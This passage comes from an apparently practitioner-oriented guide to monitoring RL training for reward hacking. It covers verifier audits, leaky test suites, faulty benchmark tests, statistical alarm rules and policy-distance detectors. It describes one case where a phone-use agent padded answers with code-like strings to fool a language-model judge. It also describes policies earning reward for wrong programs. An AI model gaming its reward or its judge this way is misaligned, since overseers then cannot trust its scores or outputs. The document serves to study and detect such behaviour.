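The judges without a checklist may have been somewhat harsh, because they were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The study also has only one training run for each combination of field and verifier, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs. Still, the same panel reversed its verdict on whether training had helped when it was given different instructions. A reference metric built like the proxy can miss the same things the proxy misses. This may be why HealthBench, which also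 uses checklists and puts about 76% of their weight on things to include, didn't reveal the decline under the strong verifier.

### Scoring outputs of known quality

Before training, a team can run its metric on outputs that people have already judged good or bad. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a benchmark in which an agent uses apps on a simulated phone, for example to answer messages or book cabs. Their verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions written by human annotators. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges whether free text, such as the email's body, means the same as the annotators' version.

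The researchers labelled 450 attempts by hand as successes or failures. The verifier's verdicts matched 98% of the labels. It accepted 95% of the successes, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successes. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model all the actions and requirements at once and asked for a verdict. This simpler judge's verdicts matched only 72% of the labels, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were successes.

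Both versions used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The improvement came from splitting the task into small questions and using a program for those with exact answers. A team with a poor judge may therefore improve it more by restructuring the task than by paying for a larger model.

The labelled set needs plenty of bad outputs that look good. Otherwise a lenient judge can score well by accepting almost everything. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the candidate judges that Mahmoud and colleagues rejected, denied credit that the panel gave in only 1% of all judgments on medical criteria, but gave credit that the panel denied in 37%.

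### Altering good outputs

A team can also make small changes to good outputs and check whether the verdict changes only when it should. Froger and colleagues altered the annotators' correct actions, in some cases keeping the solution valid and in others breaking it. With a verifier like theirs, swapping two independent actions shouldn't affect the verdict, but sending the reply to a different email should turn a pass into a failure.

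For written answers, the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest which changes to try. They used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic but didn't make the required claim.

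Suppose a criterion requires a medical answer to name a drug and give its dose. A tester could take a correct answer and delete the dose, replace the drug with a related one, or mention the condition without naming any drug. The metric should reject all three altered answers. If the tester only rewords the correct answer or moves a paragraph, the metric should still accept the result.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A team that switches to a better model should therefore repeat the same tests. Froger and colleagues warn that these tests only catch behaviour that somebody anticipated, so passing them isn't enough.

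### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Froger and colleagues found an unexpected exploit when they used an early version of their verifier as an RL reward. It appeared in search tasks, where the agent looks up information and sends the user an answer. Sending the answer is the only action that changes anything, so the verifier's verdict depends heavily on the language model that evaluates the answer.

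The agent learned to fill these messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, it was asked to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it could now count the events, then added a long tangle of template code with nested conditions, but never named the contact. The strings led the judge to accept the message as correct.

The fix was to have the language model also check the message's style, in the same way for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The 450 labelled attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so the verifier's 99% precision may not hold for a policy trained against it.

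Anyone reading the message about the calendar would have seen that it contained no answer. During training, a team should therefore regularly read the outputs with the highest proxy reward, where a successful exploit is most likely to appear. A random sample may miss the exploit until the policy uses it often. Reading the outputs that the reference metric scores highest can also reveal weaknesses in that metric.

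### Comparing hidden and visible tests

In coding, a team can compare results on the tests that supply the reward with results on held-out tests. A program that passes the reward tests but fails the held-out ones may be wrong in a way the reward tests can't detect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains on tests with such gaps. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the relevant data.

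The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion set, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and five for passing the additional ones. All ten runs used the same exercises, number of steps (400) and other settings. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other exercises, using the more thorough tests.

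The runs that trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward but finished 0.20 points behind on the other exercises. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests inflated the reward without doing much measurable harm to the policy.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined 11 exercises where wrong programs repeatedly earned reward. In nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'. The policy seems to have earned reward for errors it already made rather than learning new ones.

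A constant gap between visible and hidden results may therefore mean only that the visible tests are lenient, but a gap that widens during training, as it did with the weak verifier on medical questions, is more worrying.

Zhang also found a way to locate the gaps before training, using little compute. In this audit, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share was a good predictor of which exercises would later have failing programs rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On training exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The audit is less reliable for exercises the model rarely solves. One exercise was not flagged because the only program that passed its original tests also passed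 the additional ones, but more than half of its rewarded programs later failed the additional tests.

A correct program can fail a hidden test. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that earned reward but failed the hidden tests, and classed 47.6% as wrong. The others included correct programs rejected by a faulty test, programs tested on invalid inputs, and programs that ran out of time. The estimate depends on the rules for classifying failures, and two earlier versions of Zhang's rules gave 69% and 60%. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

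The reassuring result on harm applies to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises. With five runs per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of cases where only wrong programs earned reward, though the measurements for one model were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. Longer tasks and more capable models may give a policy more opportunities to exploit weak tests.

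### When hidden tests reject correct work

Hidden tests can be faulty even in a carefully screened benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, has 500 problems taken from reported issues in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when releasing leading models.

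In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working fixes.

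The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, which is still enough to mislead a team. If a policy really is improving and has started to fix difficult bugs in ways the test writers didn't expect, the proxy reward will rise while the hidden score stays flat, which looks just like reward hacking.

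Faulty tests can also favor models that have memorized the benchmark's solutions, which OpenAI was concerned models had seen during training. If a test demands the exact details of the official fix, a model that has memorized the fix can pass, while one that solves the problem independently may fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. A team using hidden tests should therefore have someone competent read a sample of the outputs the tests reject, as well as some they accept. Reading the rejected outputs is especially important when the hidden score stops improving, because faulty tests may account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

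### Tracking length, format and task type

Response length is easy to measure and often changes when a policy finds a shortcut to higher reward. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends recording the distribution of response lengths before RL begins and investigating if the average changes by more than 30% or the variance by more than 50%. A shrinking variance can mean that the policy is settling on a single template, even if the average hasn't changed. The guide also suggests investigating when more than 20% of responses reach the maximum length, because the limit then hides how long they would have been.

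These thresholds are rules of thumb, and they would have flagged all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Average length grew 4.1-fold in medicine and 2.4-fold in science with the weak verifier, and 2.8-fold and 1.6-fold with the strong one. Length alone therefore wouldn't have shown which verifier the policy was exploiting. But the warnings about the strong verifier's runs would still have been of some use, given how far the conciseness rating fell in medicine.

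Format is worth tracking in the same way, for example by counting headings, bullet points, disclaimers and unusual characters. Counting curly brackets would probably have exposed the phone agent's exploit early.

Averages can also hide problems in a small part of the data. In Zhang's main experiment, about half of the rewarded programs that failed the additional tests came from 18 of the 250 training exercises. A team that breaks its results down by exercise or task type can find these cases and repair the tests. Results for small groups can be unreliable, however. On held-out exercises that the audit had flagged, training on the original tests seemed to lower the first model's score by 1.6 points, but the difference was in the opposite direction for the second model. The number of examples a group needs depends on the size of the drop the team wants to detect.

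Measuring the same prompts at every checkpoint also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question across checkpoints, false claims rose as the policy met more of the checklist. This relationship didn't appear when they pooled all their questions and checkpoints, because difficult questions tended to produce both low checklist scores and many errors.

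## Deciding when a fall is an alarm

A policy's score on a reference metric changes from one evaluation to the next even when the policy stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which prompts are used, since a different set might be easier or harder. An alarm rule has to tell this noise apart from a real fall many times in one run without raising frequent false alarms.

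### Sampling error and sample size

Suppose a policy passes 300 of 500 test prompts, or 60%. If the prompts are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of a pass rate p on n prompts is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. This is roughly how far the measured rate tends to lie from the rate the policy would achieve on the whole pool. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side, here 55.7% to 64.3%, contains the pool rate about 95% of the time.

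The difference between two checkpoints' pass rates includes the sampling error of both. If one checkpoint passes 60% of 500 prompts and the next passes 55% of 500 fresh prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. The five-point fall is 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 that a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level requires.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. For pass rates p₁ and p₂ on two independent sets of prompts, and a difference δ between them, the number per checkpoint is

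n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% therefore takes about 1,530 prompts per checkpoint. With 500 prompts, the test would detect it only 36% of the time. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

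These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark of this kind, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the grouping and 0.44 points when ignoring it. Ignoring the grouping shrinks the standard error as much as having about nine times as many questions would.

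Other sources of noise can also make the reported error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If the real error is twice the reported one, a fall of two reported standard errors is only one real standard error, and noise alone produces a fall at least that large about 16% of the time. The paper also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. A team can likewise check its alarm rule by running it on repeated evaluations of one checkpoint, where every alarm is false.

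### Reusing the same prompts

When two checkpoints answer different prompts, part of the noise in comparing them comes from one set being easier than the other. Using the same prompts for both removes much of this noise.

Suppose the first checkpoint passes 300 of 500 prompts and the second passes 275 of the same 500. Between the two, 45 prompts went from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. Each prompt's change is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of these changes is 65/500 − (25/500)² = 0.1275. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1275/500), or 1.6 points, so the same five-point fall is now 3.1 standard errors. Replacing the bracket in the sample-size formula with 0.1275 reduces the requirement from 1,530 prompts to 400.

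Pairing saves fewer prompts if many answers change by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Pairing reduces only the data noise. Wang compared many models that answered each question once and found that the error of a paired difference was usually about the same as the error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the example needs about 750 prompts, roughly half the number needed without pairing.

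Sampling several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers eventually stop helping because only data noise is left.

Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. There was no meaningful difference between the runs in an unpaired analysis. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. Averaging over checkpoints takes no extra computation, but it would delay an alarm because results from before the fall stay in the average. Taking several answers from the current checkpoint avoids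 the delay but takes more computation.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a shortcut for reducing noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the behaviour being measured and can turn prediction noise, which sampling more answers per question would reduce, into data noise, which it wouldn't.

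Reusing prompts can also make a curve look more trustworthy than it is. As Wang points out, a training curve measured on fixed questions shows only one kind of noise, prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. A smooth decline on 100 prompts may be real for those prompts but not appear on another 100.

### Three alarm rules

To use a two-checkpoint test, the team must still decide which checkpoints to compare and how to allow for making a new comparison after every evaluation. The simplest rule avoids the statistics and raises an alarm when the score falls k evaluations in a row.

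This rule needs no estimate of the noise, but it treats a fall of 0.1 points the same as a fall of 10. It can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the true score falls by one point per evaluation and the difference between successive measured scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. Each measured score will be lower than the last only about two-thirds of the time, so the count keeps returning to zero.

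Another rule compares each score with the best so far and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a set number of standard errors. With a limit of three and a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, the score must fall by more than 6.6 points. Six evaluations give 15 pairs of an earlier and a later score. If the policy's true score stays flat and the noise is normally distributed, each pair has a 0.135% chance of showing a fall that large, so the chance of any false alarm is at most about 2%. With a limit of two standard errors, this bound rises to about 34%. The best of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one, which makes later scores look worse, but the bound already accounts for this because it includes every pair.

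The best-score rule doesn't account for how long a drop lasts. If a policy loses four points and stays there, the rule may take a long time to raise an alarm, even though ten scores in a row around four points below the old level would be strong evidence of a fall.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses that evidence by adding up shortfalls over time. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, a set of lecture notes, describes it mainly as a way to detect gradual shifts. It works as follows:

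1. Choose a baseline μ₀, the score expected if nothing is wrong, and the fall δ that the test should detect.
2. Start the sum S at zero.
3. After each evaluation with score x, add μ₀ − δ/2 − x to the sum. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if S exceeds a threshold h.

Scores near the baseline lower the sum towards zero, and scores more than δ/2 below the baseline raise it. The hypothetical run below has a baseline of 60, a δ of 5 and a threshold of 5.

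| Evaluation | Score | 57.5 − score | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 57 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 55 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the eighth evaluation. The score never declines twice in a row, so a rule with k = 2 does not raise one. The score falls at most six points below its best, so the best-score rule with a 6.6-point limit does not either.

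The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when a language model has reasoned for long enough, gives the standard guarantee for a sum of log-likelihood ratios. If the threshold for that sum is log γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ observations. Each log-likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is after the change than before it. For normally distributed scores with standard error σ, this ratio is δ/σ² times the amount added in step 3, so the average wait is at least exp(hδ/σ²). In the example, where σ = 2.2 points, the average wait is at least 175 evaluations.

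The average wait between false alarms is different from the chance of a false alarm during a run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) draws this distinction for detectors that check a model's text word by word. If false alarms come once in 100 evaluations on average, each evaluation has about a 1% chance of one, and a healthy run with 20 evaluations has about an 18% chance of at least one.

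A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The delay also depends on the size of the fall. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM on pass/fail results to detect when a company's hosted model becomes less accurate. In its formula, the expected delay scales with 1/Δ², where Δ is the drop in accuracy, so halving the drop makes detection take four times as long.

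A team therefore has to decide which falls it cares about. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes that the quality of any model changes eventually and that enough data will reveal even the smallest change. Setting δ in advance keeps a team with 50,000 test prompts from stopping a run over a fall of half a point.

A CUSUM is harder to set up for a training run than for a factory, where the target is known. The reference metric is supposed to rise during training, so a baseline set early is soon too low, and the policy could lose all its later gains before the sum begins to grow. Averaging several scores after the curve has levelled off gives a reasonable baseline and avoids setting it too high from one lucky peak, but this method can't detect a decline before then. For a run that may decline from the start, the initial policy's score can serve as the baseline. JMP's *Statistical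 Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, documentation for a statistics program, describes starting the sum above zero in such cases, which speeds up detection of an early problem and has little effect on false alarms.

### Looking at every new result

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if a team runs it once, and rerunning it until something turns up gives a much higher rate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this on streams of scores from a language-model judge. The common practice of rerunning a 5% test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives gave a false alarm 75% of the time on streams where nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, kept to its intended false-alarm rate after careful calibration, but it caught one real change in the judge only 8% of the time.

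Li instead uses an e-process, which works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the healthy pass rate is 60% and a gambler starts with £1. After each fresh prompt, a failure multiplies the money by 1.12 and a pass multiplies it by 0.92. If the pass rate is still 60%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. If the pass rate has fallen to 50%, the money tends to reach £20 after roughly 200 prompts. At 55%, it takes nearly 600.

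A change in the judge can also cause an alarm. If the reference metric depends on a commercial language model, an unannounced update may make its grading stricter, lowering the policy's score even though the policy is no worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with human grades and having the current judge regrade them regularly. Training the policy can't change those outputs, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a real version change in all 60 test runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt that also disturbed the main monitor, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

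### Two declines in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the decline-counting rule on a simulated computing cluster shared by many training jobs. Most jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL against a reward model. The rule stopped a job after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score, kept the job's best checkpoint and gave its processors to other jobs.

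The simulator generated 200 jobs at a time, about 80% of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 10 to 30 points. In the other 40%, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The rule used only the scores. The table compares the rule with stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, levelled off.

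| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines (k = 2) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training-loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop all at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The 1.5% false-positive rate appears to be a share of all jobs without reward hacking, including non-RLHF ones, because stopping every RLHF job would give a rate of 64.5% rather than 100%. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate is about 2.3%, which is still low.

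The loss-based rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in healthy and hacking runs. Zhang and colleagues built this behavior into the simulator, so the rule's failure illustrates their assumption but doesn't test it. The assumption is plausible, though, because the loss reflects what the algorithm optimizes, not the true objective.

The two-decline rule got worse as the scores became noisier. The noise below is the standard deviation of each score.

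| Noise | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 3 points | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 points | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 8 points | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 12 points | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results depend on large falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, the HealthBench score fell only 1.6 points from its peak, and no rule that looks at single scores would reliably detect a fall that small with three points of noise.

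The rule stopped an average of 127 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3, 2 with k = 4 and none with k = 5. Since roughly 92 jobs were hacking, k = 1 must have stopped at least 35 jobs that weren't hacking, and k = 3 must have missed at least 35 hacking jobs. The larger values failed because the scores peaked late, leaving few evaluations in which to count declines.

Every training curve in these experiments was simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records. Some evidence from real runs suggests that stopping early on a warning can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training runs of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 when a reward-hacking detector gave a warning. The resulting policies won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than policies from ordinary training or from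 training with a KL penalty. But that detector doesn't use a reference metric, so the result doesn't support counting declines in particular.

### When a healthy run levels off

Two declines in a row were unlikely in the simulated healthy runs because their scores kept rising. Real healthy runs often level off, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong verifier did on HealthBench after step 350. Once scores are flat, chance alone determines their order, so two declines in a row are more likely.

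Evaluating after every 15% of training gives six scores before the end of the run. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, all 720 orderings of the six scores are equally likely. Of these, 349 contain no two consecutive declines, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 349/720, or 51.5%. In the simulation, the rule stopped 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs. The same calculation for other settings gives the following false-alarm rates.

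| Consecutive declines required | 6 evaluations | 10 evaluations | 20 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 77.3% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 10.9% |

Using more prompts makes each decline smaller, but the percentages stay the same because the rule doesn't depend on the size of a decline. More prompts do help the best-score rule and the CUSUM, because less noise lets the team lower both thresholds without adding false alarms.

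A run that flattens only towards the end will have fewer false alarms than the table gives, because its earlier scores are rising. Noise that carries over from one evaluation to the next would also change the number of false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to increase false positives in their own setup. Stopping a flat run may do little harm if the team keeps the best checkpoint, since further training might not have improved the policy. The harm is greater when the plateau is temporary, or when the team concludes that the policy was hacking its reward and changes a reward that was working.

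One improvement is to require both a minimum number of declines and a minimum total drop, for example two consecutive declines that together exceed three standard errors. This would remove most false alarms on flat runs, but it would also miss small falls.

### How often to evaluate

In the EvalStop simulation, the rule saved more computing time when evaluations were more frequent. It saved 24.1% of the planned computing time with an evaluation after every 5% of training, 14.8% at 10% intervals, 9.9% at 15%, 4.8% at 20% and 0.7% at 30%. At 30% intervals, a run is evaluated 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. A score that peaks after 55% of training will normally be higher at 60% than at 30%, so the evaluations can show only one decline, at 90%.

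Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of frequent evaluation can outweigh the extra resources it uses. On flat runs, however, frequent evaluation also causes many more false alarms. Evaluating at 5% intervals gives 19 evaluations before the end of the run, and the probability of seeing two consecutive falls at some point is then about 96%. A team that evaluates more often should therefore raise k or switch to a rule that accounts for the size of falls. A CUSUM suits frequent evaluation better, because it combines evidence from many small evaluations instead of requiring each one to be accurate.

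The evaluations also need to continue throughout the run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models learning to code by RL and found that the step at which detectable reward hacking became dominant varied substantially between training recipes, and between repeated runs of the same recipe. The initial rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict that step. So a team that saw hacking at step 400 in its last run can't safely wait until step 350 of the next one to start evaluating. Deng and colleagues instead train a simulator on a few smaller runs to predict the range of likely onset steps. They used it to find task orders that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking set in.

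Evaluating only the first and last checkpoints can show that a policy has learned to hack its reward, but not when. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this comparison can make the point where a shortcut becomes obvious look like the point where it first appears. It recommends collecting evidence from before the onset, during the rise and afterwards. Since storing a checkpoint usually takes fewer resources than evaluating it, a team can save checkpoints more often than it evaluates them and evaluate the skipped ones later.

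A slow decline is hard to see even with frequent evaluation. Suppose the best checkpoint scores ten points higher than the initial policy and the alarm needs a fall of five points. If the true score follows the earlier worked example of Gao and colleagues' law, a run without a KL penalty will have lasted more than twice as long as it should have by the time the alarm goes off.

### Stopping on a bound instead of a score

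*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers a rule that stops before any fall happens and doesn't need a reference metric during training. It needs only θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's. The rule stops training at the first step where

[J(next) − J(now)] / ‖η(next) − η(now)‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR‖.

J is a policy's expected proxy reward and η is the policy's point in the polytope of policies, so the left side is the proxy gain per unit of policy movement. On the right, MR is the proxy reward after a projection that removes everything a change of policy can't affect. Its length, ‖MR‖, is the largest possible proxy gain per unit of movement.

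Dividing the left side by ‖MR‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the policy's direction of movement and the proxy's direction. The rule stops when that angle exceeds 90° − θ. The true objective could lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the policy's movement. It would then be more than 90° from the direction of movement, and any further step in that direction would lower it.

In the earlier field example, the walker heads north and then follows a wall northwest, gaining 71 metres northward for every 100 walked, a rate of 0.71. If the true objective may be up to 60° from north, the limit is sin 60°, or 0.87, and the walker should stop at the wall because 0.71 is below it. If the true objective can be at most 30° from north, the limit is 0.5 and the walker can carry on.

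The inequality above comes from the paper's theorem and its corollary. The paper's pseudocode reverses it, apparently by mistake. A walker who followed the pseudocode would stop in the open field, where northward progress is fastest.

The rule is cautious because it is designed for the worst direction the bound allows. With a bound of 60°, the true objective could also lie 60° west of north. The walker would then get 97 metres closer to it for every 100 walked along the wall, and stopping would forgo that progress.

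Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small simulated environments where they had measured how often the true reward falls. It prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Losses were smallest in the randomly generated worlds, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest in grids where the agent had to avoid a cliff. They also tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

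This scheme is much harder to apply to language models. Their possible states include every partial response, so a team could only estimate η from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be resource-intensive and noisy. They suggest estimating the bound θ from how the reward model was trained, or from a costly direct measure of the true objective, such as expert judgement. With a direct measure, the rule still depends on a reference metric, though not at every checkpoint.

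The rule still prevents a fall in true reward if θ is larger than necessary or if the training algorithm doesn't follow the slowing path that the theory expects, though it may stop training at a poor point. If θ is smaller than the real angle, the policy can in the worst case lose as much true reward as it would have without a stopping rule.

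## Detecting divergence when the true objective is seldom observed

Alarm rules like these need a new reference score at regular intervals, and some teams can't get one. A city may not learn how a traffic policy affects commutes until months after installing it. A hospital's specialists may have time to grade only two of forty checkpoints. Several research groups have therefore looked for warning signs in things a team can always measure, such as the policy's actions or the reward model's internal activity.

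### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, Polynomaly, after finding that true reward could collapse abruptly with little warning in the earlier trend. Each task comes with a trusted policy, which humans have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. A detector has to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without using their true reward. The researchers' own detectors work as follows:

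1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic and 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, record the situation and how likely the unknown policy is to take each possible action.
3. Calculate how likely the trusted policy would be to take each action in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
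5. Combine all the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The researchers tried two measures of distance. Write P for the unknown policy's distribution, Q for the trusted policy's, and M for the average of the two. Then

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

where the sum runs over all actions a. (Most textbooks call the second formula the squared Hellinger distance.) Both are zero when the policies agree completely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and the Hellinger formula can't exceed 1. Ordinary KL divergence, by contrast, becomes infinite if one policy takes an action that the other never takes.

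In the pandemic simulator, the policy can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions. Suppose that on some day the trusted policy has probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% for these actions, and the unknown policy has 70%, 10% and 20%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 and the Hellinger distance is 0.24.

The mean and the range detect different kinds of change. If one policy is 0.1 away from the trusted policy at every step, and another matches the trusted policy on 90% of steps but is 1.0 away on the rest, both have a mean distance of 0.1, but the first has a range of 0 and the second has a range of 1.

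### How well the distances worked

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The pandemic task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, so there are 42 pairs to compare. The detector that used the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 88.1%. The one that used the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked 19 correctly, for an AUROC of 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

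| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging highway, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging highway, velocity measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging highway, velocity in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
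| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Both mean-based detectors did little better than guessing on the highway task where larger policies stop the merging car, though a person can easily spot that behaviour. The range-based detector did better on that task and the pandemic task, but worse on the other three. A team without labels could not have known which detector to use.

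The researchers also report each detector's best F1 score over all possible thresholds, which ranges from 0.58 to 0.92. On the first task, all three detectors have a best F1 of 0.824, but a detector could get the same score by calling all ten policies problematic, without telling them apart.

The evidence is also limited in other ways. Two of the tasks have only three acceptable policies, so a change in one policy's score could move the AUROC by up to 33 points in the bottleneck task. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out any that seemed ambiguous. A real training run would probably produce many ambiguous policies around the point where the true objective starts to fall.

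The policies also differ in size, whereas a team monitoring a run has to compare successive checkpoints of one policy. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, and the policies that exploited the proxy were mostly larger, so distance from the trusted policy may partly reflect size. These results don't show how early in a run the distance would start to rise.

### Why improvement also looks suspicious

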